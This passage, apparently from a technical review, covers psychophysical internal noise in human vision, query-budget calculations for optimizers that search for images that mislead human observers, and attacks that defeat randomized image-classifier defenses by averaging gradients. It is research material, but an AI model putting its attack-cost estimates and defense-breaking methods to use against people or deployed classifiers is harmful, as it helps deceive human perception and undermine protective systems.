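The same people then did an equivalent-noise experiment with contrast jitter. The linear amplifier model fitted the thresholds well, but its estimate of internal noise was about four times as high for fine stripes as for coarse ones. Baldwin and colleagues simulated the experiment using the response functions from the pedestal data. The simulation produced a similar pattern, with an even larger apparent increase in noise, and this changed little when they held the true noise constant. The increase in noise estimated with the linear model therefore mostly reflected a change in gain.

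The optics of the eye account for part of the lower gain, because they blur fine patterns more than coarse ones. Baldwin and colleagues calculated that this blur explained a small part of the change in z for four observers, but about half for the fifth, whose pupils were much wider during the experiment.

Ng, Pham and colleagues (2026) looked at optical errors more directly in *Internal noise may not be so internal*, a conference poster on a study still in progress. They measured the focusing errors that remained in the eyes of 16 healthy adults, who then did equivalent-noise tasks for colour and motion in their usual glasses or contact lenses. People with larger uncorrected errors had higher estimates of internal noise in both tasks. Ordinary errors such as astigmatism affected the colour task, while smaller and more complex distortions affected the motion task.

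These are correlations in a small sample, but they fit the calculation by Baldwin and colleagues. A constant blur weakens the pattern in the same way at every showing, so it does not itself make answers vary. But it reduces the signal, so existing noise has a larger effect, and the equivalent-noise method counts this as additional noise.

The difference between noise and gain matters less when an optimizer works on a single image, because answers depend only on the ratio g(x)/s_int. It matters more when someone uses a laboratory threshold to predict how people will respond to a different image. If noise were the reason people miss faint fine stripes, they would also have trouble detecting fine changes in a bold pattern. If the reason is low gain, the disadvantage for fine detail may disappear once the image has enough contrast.

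### Three methods on the same people

*Individual differences in internal noise are consistent across two measurement techniques* (Vilidaite and Baker, 2017) compared equivalent noise, pedestals and double-pass agreement in seven people. The stimuli were coarse stripes, and the external noise was contrast jitter.

The equivalent-noise experiment added little to an ordinary detection test. All seven observers had nearly perfect efficiency, so their thresholds in strong noise were almost the same. The estimate of internal noise therefore depended almost entirely on the threshold without external noise. An ordinary detection test measures that threshold, which depends on gain as well as noise.

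Vilidaite and Baker next used each person's thresholds to predict their agreement across two passes. The average error was 0.11 for predictions from the pedestal data and 0.14 for predictions from the linear amplifier model. Both sets of predictions were reasonably accurate when the external noise was weak or absent, but overestimated agreement when it was strong. The observers' internal noise may have increased with the external noise, but Vilidaite and Baker also suggest that observers may have pressed the wrong button by mistake, preferred the first or second display, or followed habits such as choosing the opposite display to last time.

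Seven people are too few for a study of individual differences, so the researchers recruited 46 more for the pedestal and double-pass experiments and excluded six who performed at chance. Among the remaining 40, people with a higher noise estimate from the pedestal data gave the same answer less often when a trial was repeated (a correlation of −0.68). Gain was not significantly correlated with this agreement (−0.14). This is good evidence that the pedestal and double-pass methods measure something in common. But everyone did both experiments in a single session of about an hour, so inattention could have both raised a person's thresholds and lowered their agreement.

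### Constant noise and noise that grows

Equivalent-noise and double-pass experiments can disagree even when both are done well, because part of the internal noise may depend on the stimulus. Suppose that internal noise has a constant part with standard deviation σ₀ and an induced part that is m times the external noise. Its variance is then σ₀² + m²σ_ext², and the threshold of an otherwise ideal observer satisfies

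c² = σ₀² + (1 + m²) σ_ext².

This is still a straight line. The observer in the table could have a σ₀ of 2.5% and an m of 0.75, and the fit would give an equivalent noise of 2.0%, since 2.5 / √(1 + 0.75²) = 2.0. The induced noise appears in the fit as a loss of efficiency, because each unit of external noise raises the threshold more than it would for an ideal observer.

An observer with no induced noise could have the same thresholds. Suppose they have the same constant noise of 2.5%, but use a poorly chosen filter that lets in 1.25 times as much external noise as the ideal one. The slope is again 1.25², or 1.56.

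A double-pass experiment would distinguish these two observers. At 8% external noise and with no signal, the observer with induced noise would have a k of 0.81 and agree with themselves on about 71% of trials. The observer with the poor filter would have a k of only 0.25 and agree on about 89%, because the filter lets in the same unwanted external noise on both passes, whereas induced noise is new each time. Double-pass estimates made with strong external noise therefore mainly reflect induced noise, as Neri noted. Equivalent noise describes the internal noise that remains when there is little or no external noise.

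Researchers disagree about how much induced noise there is. Lu and Dosher's perceptual template model, a widely used alternative to the linear amplifier, includes internal noise that grows with the contrast of the stimulus. This explains why people's repeated responses agree less often than the linear model predicts. Baker and Meese think suppression can explain the same result, because when grain weakens the response, the constant internal noise becomes larger relative to it. They accept that induced noise may also contribute, but point out that induced noise could not make the target look fainter. Baldwin and colleagues also cite a study in which internal noise did not increase with contrast.

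When an optimizer makes small changes, the floor matters most and induced noise hardly affects the result. Suppose an observer has a σ₀ of 2.5% and an m of 0.75, starts by saying "yes" half the time, and has induced noise proportional to how far a change shifts the decision variable. A change that shifts it by 0.25% raises the rate of "yes" answers from 50% to 54%. Doubling the change raises the rate to about 58%, almost doubling the effect.

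Induced noise matters more when an optimizer makes large changes. With a 10% shift, the same observer answers "yes" about 90% of the time. Doubling the shift to 20% raises this only to 91%, because the internal noise nearly doubles too. No change of this kind, however large, could raise it further.

That limit may apply mainly to changes that contain a lot of irrelevant grain. In Baker and Meese's experiment, contrast jitter produced much higher agreement than white noise, so a large change confined to the relevant features might induce much less internal noise. An optimizer that tries random pixel patterns would be less likely to benefit.

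A photograph already contains plenty of contrast, so detecting a change to it is more like detecting contrast added to an existing pattern, called a pedestal, than detecting a pattern on a blank screen. In the pedestal experiment by Baldwin and colleagues, a faint pedestal lowered thresholds by a factor of two to three. At higher pedestal contrasts, thresholds rose again, on average roughly as the pedestal contrast to the power of 0.6, so a tenfold increase in pedestal contrast would raise the threshold about fourfold. A small change may therefore be easy to detect where a photograph has a faint pattern and much harder to detect where the pattern is bold. The experiment measured only how well people detect contrast, so it doesn't show how much noise affects the choice between "cat" and "dog".

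### Where the variation enters

Thresholds and agreement show how much noise reaches the decision, but usually not where it came from. Some noise is unavoidable at the eye, because the number of photons that arrive varies randomly. Nerve cells add more, since the channels that carry their electrical signals open and close partly at random.

Malo, Esteve-Taboada and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the contribution of early and late noise in vision*, tried to separate early noise, which arises in the light receptors and the retina, from late noise, which arises at or just before the decision. In their model, the observer's internal response is

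y = S(x + n_ext + n_early) + n_late,

where S stands for the fixed processing between eye and decision. Early noise passes through S together with the stimulus, but late noise does not. Malo and colleagues show that thresholds alone can separate the two only if some of the stimuli contain substantial external noise. If experimenters measure the whole psychometric function, they can separate them without any.

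Their estimate of early noise was much lower than the noise a detailed model of the retina predicts for cone cells. They think this may be because early vision removes much of the receptors' noise. But the estimate depends on their choice of S, which they describe as somewhat simplistic. For an optimizer, early noise matters because it might remove a weakness instead of hiding it.

Sensory noise might also vary from trial to trial, so that a person sees a line's tilt precisely on one trial and vaguely on the next. Researchers have suggested such variation for short-term visual memory. *Variable precision in visual perception* (2018) tested the idea with 11 tasks in which people judged orientation without having to remember it. Five experiments initially seemed to provide strong evidence for variable precision. Only one still did after the analysis allowed for decision noise and for people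 judging horizontal and vertical lines better than slanted ones. That evidence also disappeared when the models included decision rules that were not ideal. A fixed amount of sensory noise seems to be enough to explain simple judgments like these, although the tasks did not include recognizing objects.

Variation can also come from the criterion, the level of evidence at which someone switches from "no" to "yes". Signal detection theory normally treats it as fixed, partly because moving it at random would only make the observer less accurate. *Separating Decision and Encoding Noise in Signal Detection Tasks* (Cabrera, Lu and Dosher, 2015) reviews evidence that it moves. For example, people do worse when a rating scale has more categories, possibly because they have trouble keeping the extra boundaries in place.

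The evidence is mixed, however. Cabrera and colleagues describe a word recognition experiment in which people judged groups of one, two or four words. The experimenters assumed that combining several words would change the noise in memory but not the noise in the criterion, and concluded that the criterion varied a great deal. Other researchers criticized this conclusion, and found almost no criterion noise when they combined ratings with a task in which people chose among four alternatives.

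In the observer model, a shifting criterion has the same effect as additional internal noise. If the criterion moves at random from trial to trial with standard deviation s_c, the probability of a "yes" is Φ(g(x)/√(s_int² + s_c²)). An ordinary yes/no experiment can estimate only the total variance, s_int² + s_c². To separate the two sources, Cabrera and colleagues propose showing the same noisy stimuli several times and asking for confidence ratings. Simulations suggest that the ratings and their agreement across showings are enough to estimate both kinds of noise.

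A shifting criterion would be a greater problem for an optimizer that shows one image at a time than for one that shows pairs. A person who sees two images together and picks the more catlike one can compare them directly, and a general reluctance to say "cat" affects both equally. Many of the estimates of k come from paired tasks, so they may leave out some of the variation in a task that asks for "cat" or "dog" after a single image.

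A moving criterion is also not always random. If it drifts slowly or depends on recent answers, an experimenter could predict part of the movement, and Cabrera and colleagues note that this part is not strictly noise. The same is true of the response habits that Vilidaite and Baker mention. But these habits still make the answers misleading for an optimizer that does not model them.

### Wrong calculations

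Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that researchers blame noise for too much of the variation in behaviour, and that much of this variation comes from the brain using an imperfect calculation, especially in difficult tasks such as recognizing objects.

In their first example, a politician receives two approval ratings each week, one from a poll of 900 people and one from a poll of 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll nine times as much weight. If the politician weights the two equally, the result varies more from week to week. With a true rating of 60%, its standard deviation is about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the best estimate. Averaging adds no randomness, but it leaves more of the polls' sampling error in the result.

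Beck and colleagues simulated an observer who judges whether a striped patch leans left or right. Each image contained a little random variation to represent noise in the eye. They compared a filter that was ideal for the task with one designed for stripes half as wide. When both were scaled to give the same average response, the second filter's response varied 54 times as much as the first's. They attribute more than 98% of the second filter's variability to the poor choice of filter.

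They also consider whether the randomness of individual nerve cells could be the main limit. In their simulated network, adding more cells made independent noise average out until it hardly affected the result. But when the network gave too much weight to its less reliable input, adding cells did not remove the resulting error. They argue that the brain cannot avoid errors of this kind in complex tasks, because an exact calculation would require too much knowledge of the world or take too long.

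This argument uses "variability" more broadly than a double-pass experiment does. In another of their examples, a program that recognizes handwritten digits mistakes a tilted 2 for a 3 because its rule handles rotation badly. The program has no internal noise, so although its answers vary across different pictures of a 2, it repeats the same mistake when given the same picture again. Its mistakes therefore do not lower its agreement with itself.

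Fixed errors can increase agreement in a person who also has internal noise. If the repeatable and random parts of the decision variable both have a standard deviation of 1, the variable's correlation across passes is 0.5, and without a signal the person gives the same answer on both passes in 66.7% of trials. Adding an independent error that depends only on the picture and also has a standard deviation of 1 doubles the repeatable variance. The correlation then rises to 0.67 and agreement to about 73%, even though the calculation has become worse.

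Fixed errors in response to the visible stimulus therefore cannot explain why observers' answers differ between passes in double-pass experiments. At Neri's average k, only about 35% of the variance of the decision variable repeats on the second pass. The rest must originate in something that differs between showings, although a poor calculation may have amplified it, as the wrong filter amplified the noise in the simulated eye. When Beck and colleagues set that noise to zero, the filter's response to repeated patches stopped varying.

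Beck and colleagues' claim that poor calculation is the main source of noise in complex tasks rests mainly on examples and simulations, but they suggest ways to test it. One is to compare people's judgments of moving stripes and moving dots that carry the same amount of information about speed. If the noise comes only from their nerves, it should be the same for both. If the brain's motion filters suit stripes better than dots, as the researchers suspect, judgments of the dots should be noisier.

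A single flaw in a person's vision could cause repeatable errors that an optimizer can target, while also amplifying noise that makes those errors harder to detect. Showing the same picture twice does not guarantee that the eye receives the same input. If the person looks at a slightly different point the second time, even a completely fixed calculation could give a different answer, and a double-pass experiment would count the difference as internal noise.

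## How many answers an optimizer needs

A person's answers near the border between two labels are individually unreliable, but an optimizer can collect many and average them. The number it needs depends on what it is estimating. At two seconds a trial, an hour yields 1,800 answers.

### Comparing two versions of an image

Suppose a person calls an image "cat" on about half of its showings, and an optimizer wants to know whether a small change has altered that rate. Experimenters usually want a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. If the two rates differ by Δ, such a test needs

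n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / Δ² ≈ 3.9 / Δ²

answers for each version. Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the Gaussian cut-offs for a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes/no answer that is equally likely to go either way. Because the formula divides by the square of Δ, detecting half the difference takes four times as many answers.

| Difference in rate | Answers per version for the test | Time for both versions | Answers per version to pick the better one 80% of the time |
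|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 | 26 minutes | 35 |
| 5 points | 1,570 | 1.7 hours | 140 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 11 hours | 890 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 44 hours | 3,500 |

The last column uses a weaker standard that suits a search better. An optimizer can keep whichever version has done better so far, without proving that the change helps. If it picks the better version 80% of the time, later steps can make up for the mistakes. This takes about an eleventh as many answers as the formal test. For the earlier change that lowered the rate of "cat" answers from 60% to 56%, it takes about 215 answers per version instead of about 2,400. Even by this standard, choosing between versions that differ by one point takes almost four hours.

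The optimizer could also show both versions at once and ask which looks more like a cat. In the observer model, this halves the number of trials, from about 780 to 390 for a 10-point difference, although each trial shows two images and may take longer.

### Majority votes

When a search needs a definite answer at each step, the simplest remedy for noise is to show the same stimulus several times and take the majority answer. If each answer is right 75% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time with three answers, 90% with five and 95% with nine.

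Close to the border, a majority vote needs many more answers to be reliable. If each answer is right 55% of the time, the majority needs about 270 answers to be right 95% of the time. At 51%, it needs about 6,800.

Errors also accumulate over a series of steps. An optimizer might look for the border on the line between two images by testing the midpoint, keeping the half that should contain the border, and repeating. One wrong answer makes it discard the half that does contain the border. If every answer were right 75% of the time, a ten-step search would get every step right only 6% of the time with one answer per step, and 61% of the time with the majority of nine answers per step. Reaching 95% would take 23 answers per step. A real search would do worse, because the midpoints approach the border, where answers are close to a coin toss.

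Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that repeating every query equally often is wasteful, since some regions are noisier than others or matter more to the search. An optimizer can instead repeat each query until one answer has a clear majority. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, use a rule of this kind that works even when the reliability of the answers is unknown. For 95% confidence, its worst-case limit is about 57 comparisons if each is right 75% of the time, and about 3,100 if each is right 55% of the time. Jamieson and colleagues say the procedure is not the most efficient.

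### Estimating a gradient

Comparing versions one by one is slow when thousands of pixels could change. An optimizer can instead use yes/no answers to estimate the gradient, which covers all the pixels at once. It starts from an image near the border and makes many probes, which are copies with a small random change to every pixel. It shows each probe once and counts "cat" as +1 and any other answer as −1. It multiplies each probe's change by the answer and sums the results. Changes that tend to produce "cat" add up, while changes that make no difference tend to cancel.

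Let d be the number of dimensions, here the number of pixel values that can change. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues calculate that the number of probes needed is approximately

n = C²(d − 1) / (a²(1 − C²)).

C is the expected cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. It is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if the estimate is useless. A small step along the estimate gives, on average, a fraction C of the improvement from an equal step along the true gradient.

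The other quantity, a, measures how strongly the answers depend on the probes. It is the average, over probes, of the answer (+1 or −1) times the probe's component along the gradient, with that component measured in units of its standard deviation.

The formula follows from comparing the useful part of the estimate with the rest. Averaged over n probes, the estimate has a length of about a along the gradient. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the answers are unrelated to the probes, so the average is a random number with mean zero and variance 1/n. The squared length of this useless part is therefore about (d − 1)/n, which gives

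C ≈ a / √(a² + (d − 1)/n).

Solving for n gives the formula. It assumes that the border is nearly flat over the range of the probes.

If a noiseless observer starts exactly at the border, the answer always matches the sign of the probe's component along the gradient. Then a is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, √(2/π) or about 0.80. If a random fraction e of the answers are reversed, whatever the image, a is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so n grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e)². Reversing 5% of answers raises n by only about 23%, and reversing 25% quadruples it.

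The optimizer needs many more probes when the observer responds weakly to them. Suppose a probe one standard deviation along the gradient shifts the probability of a "cat" answer by only 10 percentage points. The average answer then changes by 0.2, because moving from −1 to +1 is a change of 2, so a is about 0.2. The optimizer then needs about 16 times as many probes as it would with a noiseless observer at the border. If the shift is only 1 point, a is 0.02 and the optimizer needs about 1,600 times as many.

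The next table applies the formula to a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with d = 10,000.

| Observer | a | Probes for C = 0.1 | Probes for C = 0.5 | Probes for C = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.80 | 160 | 5,200 | 67,000 |
| 25% of answers reversed | 0.40 | 630 | 21,000 | 270,000 |
| Shift of 10 points | 0.20 | 2,500 | 83,000 | 1.1 million |
| Shift of 1 point | 0.02 | 250,000 | 8.3 million | 107 million |

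Many of the answers are needed because there are so many pixels. Even without noise, an estimate with C = 0.5 would take almost three hours of answering. With a 10-point shift it would take 46 hours, and with a 1-point shift about 4,600 hours.

### Stronger probes and fewer dimensions

The cost of internal noise depends on the size of the probes. In the observer model, random probes around a border image act as external noise, so the noise ratio k is s_int divided by the standard deviation of the changes in g(x) that the probes cause. Working out a for this case gives

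a² = (2/π) / (1 + k²),

so internal noise multiplies the number of probes by 1 + k². A 10-point shift corresponds to a k of about 4, and the formula then gives a factor of 17, close to the figure above. But if the probes affected the decision as much as the grain in Neri's experiments did, where k averaged 1.35, the factor would be only 2.8.

An optimizer should therefore make its probes as large as it can. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues reach the same conclusion for classifiers, but note that the curvature of the border limits how large a probe can be. A large probe may land where the border runs in a different direction, and the estimate then describes a wide region instead of the slope at the image. In human observers, strong grain can also suppress the response to the features that matter and may increase the internal noise.

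Reducing the number of dimensions also reduces the number of answers needed. If the optimizer varies 50 chosen features instead of 10,000 pixels, then with a 10-point shift and C = 0.5 each gradient estimate takes about 410 answers, or 14 minutes. A search of 20 steps, with another 100 answers per step to find the border again, would take about 10,000 answers, or less than six hours. The same search over all 10,000 pixels would need about 1.7 million answers for the gradients alone, or more than 900 hours.

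Each participant in the Dutch study of word recognition judged more than 28,000 strings. That many answers would be enough for two complete searches over 50 features, but only for about a third of a single gradient estimate over 10,000 pixels. However, an optimizer limited to 50 features can't find a weakness that lies outside them.

### Repeating a stimulus or trying a new one

An optimizer that can collect ten answers will estimate a gradient better by showing ten different probes once each than by showing one probe ten times. Repeating a probe reduces the internal noise in the average answer, but the estimate still contains that probe's accidental changes in all the other directions, and only new probes can average those out.

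The double-pass agreement rate gives the size of the loss. Suppose the optimizer shows each probe r times and averages the answers, and let P_a be the proportion of probes that get the same answer on two showings. To reach the same C, it then needs

1 + (r − 1)(2P_a − 1)

times as many answers in total as it would with a new probe each time. For a noiseless observer, P_a is 1 and the factor is r, because all the repeats are wasted. With k = 1.35, P_a is about 61.5%, and showing each probe five times nearly doubles the total. If a one-standard-deviation probe shifts the answers by only 10 points, five showings add just 16%, since the answers are then mostly noise anyway. Repeating never reduces the total. Taking a majority vote instead of an average loses more, because a vote of five to four then counts as much as nine to nothing.

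The optimizer also does not need a good estimate before each step. On an even slope, many short steps based on poor estimates go, on average, in the same direction as one long step based on all the answers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw something similar when they attacked a noiseless classifier. They used up to five times the usual number of probes per step, and the results for a given total number of queries stayed about the same.

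This idea is much older than adversarial examples. Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, considered an experimenter who wants the level x at which a fixed proportion of responses are positive, but who sees only one yes or no at a time. For a target of 50%, and a rate of "yes" answers that rises with x, their rule is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + (b/n)(0.5 − yₙ),

where yₙ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and b is a positive constant. If x is the sharpness of a blurred cat, every "cat" answer makes the next image blurrier and every other answer makes it sharper.

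The steps shrink slowly enough that the search can still cover any distance. Robbins and Monro proved that x approaches the right level even if the experimenter never shows the same level twice. They also allow the experimenter to collect several answers at each level before moving, but only as a convenience.

An optimizer that moves after every answer loses little precision. *General Bounds and Finite-Time Improvement for the Kiefer-Wolfowitz Stochastic Approximation Algorithm*, by Broadie, Cicek and Zeevi, shows that the mean squared error of this procedure falls in proportion to the step size, which shrinks as 1/n. In the observer model, with the best choice of b, the typical error after n answers is about 1.25 s_int/√n in units of evidence when n is large, or about an eighth of s_int after 100 answers. Showing a single border image 100 times would measure its g(x) as precisely, but the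 experimenter would first have to know where the border was.

Finding the most misleading image is harder than finding the border. *Stochastic Estimation of the Maximum of a Regression Function* (Kiefer and Wolfowitz, 1952) adapted the method to search for a peak. At each step, the experimenter tests one level slightly above the current one and one slightly below, then moves towards the one with the better response. The two levels have to move closer together as the search goes on so that the difference in response reflects the slope at the current point. But closer levels produce a smaller difference in response, while the noise stays the same.

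Broadie and colleagues calculate the best compromise. With steps that shrink as 1/n, the mean squared error in the position of the peak falls only as 1/√n, unless the function is especially smooth. To halve the typical error, an optimizer looking for the border needs four times as many answers, while one looking for the peak needs 16 times as many. They also report that the method often performs poorly in practice because its steps are too small for the function, which makes it slow, or too large, which makes it swing back and forth. To remedy this, they adjust the steps during the search.

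Checking an optimizer's result still requires showing people the same image repeatedly. With the same power and error rate as before, confirming that people usually mislabel an image takes about 29 independent answers if they choose the wrong label 75% of the time, and about 190 if they choose it 60%.

### Limits on any search that uses comparisons

A better optimizer could make better use of its answers, but only up to a point. Jamieson and colleagues studied how well any procedure can perform when it shows pairs of options and gets unreliable answers about which is better. They give the example of fitting glasses, where the optician repeatedly asks "better or worse?" They measure the error as the difference in quality between the final choice and the best option, and derive limits that hold for any method of choosing the pairs.

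The result depends on how accurate comparisons are when two options are nearly equal. If each comparison has the same probability of being right, say 75%, however close the options are, the lower limit on the error after T comparisons shrinks exponentially, as e^(−cT/d) for some constant c. Each halving of the error may then take only a fixed number of comparisons.

If comparisons become less reliable as the options get closer, the error can't fall faster than √(d/T) in the worst case, up to a constant factor. Gaussian noise has this effect, so the limit applies to the observer model. Jamieson and colleagues note that this kind of noise matches Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a popular model of how people choose between two things. At this rate, reducing the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many comparisons. Occasional slips of the finger therefore harm a search much less than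 noise that turns close comparisons into guesses.

Asking for numerical scores instead of comparisons would not change this rate. Jamieson and colleagues found the same √(d/T) limit for an optimizer that receives a noisy score for each option. Confidence ratings from a person might therefore reduce the number of answers needed by a constant factor, but a tenfold improvement would still take a hundred times as many. With noisy measurements of the gradient, which no person can provide, the error could fall as 1/T, and a tenfold improvement would take only ten times as many measurements.

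These limits apply to the hardest problems in a class of smooth, bowl-shaped functions with a single lowest point. A broader class can't be easier in the worst case, so the limits also hold when functions with many valleys are included, although a particular function may be easier. The guarantees are less general. Jamieson and colleagues prove that their method's error falls as d√(d/T) for bowl-shaped functions, but no one has shown that human judgments of images have that shape. The guaranteed error also exceeds the limit by a factor of d, which in 50 dimensions leaves a 2,500-fold gap in the number of comparisons.

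Their method adjusts one coordinate at a time and repeats each comparison until it is confident of the result. It compares more than two points because two points on opposite sides of the lowest point may be equally good, and no number of repeats would separate them. On a bowl-shaped function, if two of three equally spaced points are equally good, the third must differ from them by a definite amount.

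*Dueling convex optimization*, as *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) describes it, began with comparisons that are better than chance by a fixed margin. Later work let the margin depend on the difference between the options, as it does in the observer model.

### Testing two inputs under the same noise

Optimizers that work on computer simulations can often avoid needing many of the extra answers that noise would otherwise require. A simulation draws its randomness from a generator, so an experimenter can run it on two different inputs with the same random draw. If the noise is a random amount added to the output, it is identical in both runs and cancels when the experimenter subtracts one output from the other.

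Using the same noise in both runs can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a slope. Suppose the noise in the output has a standard deviation of 1 and the true slope is 1. Two inputs 0.1 apart then differ by 0.1 in their true output. If each run has fresh noise, the difference between the outputs has a standard deviation of √2, so it takes 200 pairs to reduce the standard error of the average difference to 0.1, the size of the effect. With inputs 0.01 apart, it takes 20,000 pairs. If both runs have the same noise, it cancels, and a single pair gives the slope exactly, however close the inputs are.

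Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, work out the gain when the noise can also change the slope. To come within ε of the best value of a convex function in d dimensions, an optimizer that can test two inputs under each draw of the noise needs on the order of d/ε² draws. With one input per draw, it needs at least on the order of d²/ε². In 10,000 dimensions, the difference is a factor of about 10,000, ignoring constants. Testing more inputs per draw reduces the number of draws further, and with about d inputs per draw the optimizer does as well as one given the gradient for each draw.

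The gradient formula shows how n, the number of answers needed, can gain an extra factor of d. If probes have a fixed overall strength, the part of each probe that lies along the gradient typically shrinks as 1/√d. When internal noise dominates, a shrinks in the same proportion, so 1/a² grows in proportion to d, and n grows in proportion to d². Going from 100 pixels to 10,000 then multiplies the number of answers by 10,000 instead of 100. An optimizer that can reuse the noise avoids this extra factor because it can measure even a tiny change accurately.

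Duchi and colleagues report that the gap mostly disappears for linear functions, probably because an optimizer can then compare inputs that are far apart without error from curvature, so noise matters less.

This shortcut doesn't work with a person, because an experimenter can't restore the state of someone's brain before the next image. Reusing the same grain, as in a double-pass experiment, removes only the external noise from a comparison. Showing two images side by side comes closer, because the observer judges both with the same criterion and level of attention, but each image still has its own sensory noise. Jamieson and colleagues assume fresh noise for every measurement and warn against comparing their results with those for shared noise.

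### Where noise helps

Internal noise can also give an optimizer information that it couldn't get from a noiseless observer. Without noise, the observer would have answered "cat" both before and after the change that lowered the rate of "cat" answers from 60% to 56%, because g(x) stayed positive. With noise, the rate changes gradually near the border instead of jumping, so the optimizer can detect that the change helped.

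The benefit of noise is clearest when the optimizer has not found the border exactly. Suppose it centres its probes two standard deviations from the border, measured by how much the probes change g(x). Nearly all of them fall on the same side, so a noiseless observer gives the same answer almost every time, and the gradient estimate needs about 55 times as many probes as it would at the border. For an observer with k = 1.35, the factor relative to the same noiseless baseline is only about 12, including the extra probes the noise requires. The noisy observer needs fewer probes than the noiseless one once the centre is more than about 1.3 standard deviations from the border. Engineers call this kind of benefit from noise stochastic resonance.

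An optimizer could get much the same benefit from larger probes as from internal noise, because larger probes also cross the border. The optimizer has a record of what each probe contained and can use it, but it has no such record of the noise. Noise is therefore useful mainly to a search whose probes are too small or poorly placed.

The slope also flattens away from the border. In the observer model, the information that one answer gives about z = g(x)/s_int is φ(z)²/(P(1 − P)), where φ is the Gaussian density and P is the rate of "yes" answers. This is greatest at P = 50%. An answer carries about half as much information when the observer gives the same answer 90% of the time, about a ninth as much at 99%, and about one fifty-sixth as much at 99.9%.

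These figures assume that people never press the wrong button. If they press it on 1% of trials, an answer about the 99% image carries only about a seventeenth as much information as an answer about an image at the border, because the optimizer can't distinguish a rare change of judgment from a slip. An optimizer that starts from a clear photograph would therefore get very little information from answers about small changes to it. The Boundary Attack avoids this by searching along the border.

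### Answers that share their errors

All the numbers so far are for answers whose noise is independent. When adaptation or response habits link one answer to the next, averaging is less effective, to a degree that depends on how long the link lasts.

If errors shift a whole series of answers together, averaging has a ceiling. When every pair of answers to a stimulus has a correlation of ρ in its errors, n answers are worth only

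n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.05, 20 answers are worth about 10, 100 are worth 17, and 1,000 are worth 19.6. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, or 20, however many answers the optimizer collects. A correlation this small would be easy to overlook in a short experiment.

Correlation between errors does less damage when it fades quickly. If the errors of neighbouring answers have a correlation of 0.3, and that correlation is multiplied by 0.3 again with each further trial, the optimizer needs nearly twice as many answers as it would with independent errors, but more answers still keep improving its precision.

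The order of the trials can remove some shared errors. Suppose an experimenter shows one version of an image in one session and the other version in the next, and each session has its own shift with ρ = 0.05. Each version's answers then provide at most as much information as 20 independent answers, and even with unlimited trials the standard test could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 44 percentage points. If the experimenter mixes the two versions at random within each session, the shift affects both about equally and largely cancels in the comparison.

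Spreading repeats over several sessions also helps if the shifts are independent between sessions. A hundred answers from one session give as much information as 17 independent ones, but five sessions of 20 answers give as much as about 51.

Mixing does not help if the shared error belongs to a particular image, as when a person remembers a mistaken first answer to a photograph and repeats it. New probes partly avoid this because the person has given no earlier answer to them, but probes that all look like the same photograph may still remind the person of the old answer. An optimizer could also use other people's answers, since their internal noise is independent. But their g(x) may also differ, so their combined answers would lead the optimizer towards an image that misleads the group on average, and not necessarily the original person.

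## Randomized classifiers attacked by averaging gradients

A randomized defense is an image classifier that uses fresh randomness on each input to make attacks harder. Like a person, it may give different answers to the same picture. But an attacker with a copy can compute the gradient of any single run, which no experimenter can do with a person. By averaging these gradients over many runs, attackers have defeated several randomized defenses that at first looked strong.

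### Why the randomness seemed to work

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, randomized each picture before passing it to the network. Their program resizes the picture from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 by 330, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame filled with zeros, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. With this change, four networks still correctly labelled between 97% and 99% of the non-adversarial pictures that they had labelled correctly before.

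In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) put the randomness inside the network. In each layer, the program draws neurons at random, with probabilities proportional to their activity, and sets the rest to zero. With 100 draws, a neuron with 1% of the layer's activity has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, chance of being kept. If it is kept, the program divides its activity by 0.63, so its average over many runs stays the same.

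In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) rebuilt each input image. One method, total variance minimization, drops about half the pixels at random and fills the gaps with the smoothest picture that fits the rest. Another, image quilting, replaces each small patch with a similar one from a library of a million patches of unaltered photographs, and can choose at random among the ten closest matches. Guo and colleagues expected these methods to be hard to attack because they are random and an attacker cannot compute a gradient through them.

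An ordinary gradient attack takes many small steps, each building on the last. Against a randomized defense, each gradient comes from a different random draw. Suppose the classifier shifts the picture three pixels left on one run and five pixels right on the next. The first gradient shows how to adjust the pixels of the left-shifted picture, but many of those adjustments are useless or harmful to the attack once the picture has moved, and the next step may undo them.

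The attacker can avoid this by fixing the random pattern, but the attack may then work only against that pattern. Xie and colleagues built attacks on the network without randomization, with one fixed pattern, and with 21 fixed patterns together, then tested the altered pictures under new random patterns. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3, an image-recognition network, on those pictures. The iterative attack takes many gradient steps, while the single-step attack takes one large step.

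| Patterns used to build the attack | Iterative attack, same patterns | Iterative attack, random patterns | Single-step attack, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain network) | 0% | 96.9% | 52.4% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 97.4% | 51.8% |
| 21 | 0.6% | 62.9% | 32.8% |

The iterative attack almost always succeeded on the patterns it had used and usually failed on others. It could fail even when very little changed. In another experiment, the picture could take only four positions, one pixel apart. An iterative attack built on three of them left the classifier 70% accurate on the fourth.

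Xie and colleagues accepted that an attack on all 12,528 patterns at once would be stronger, but called it "computationally impossible" and said it might not converge. However, an attacker needs only a sample of the patterns.

### Expectation over transformation

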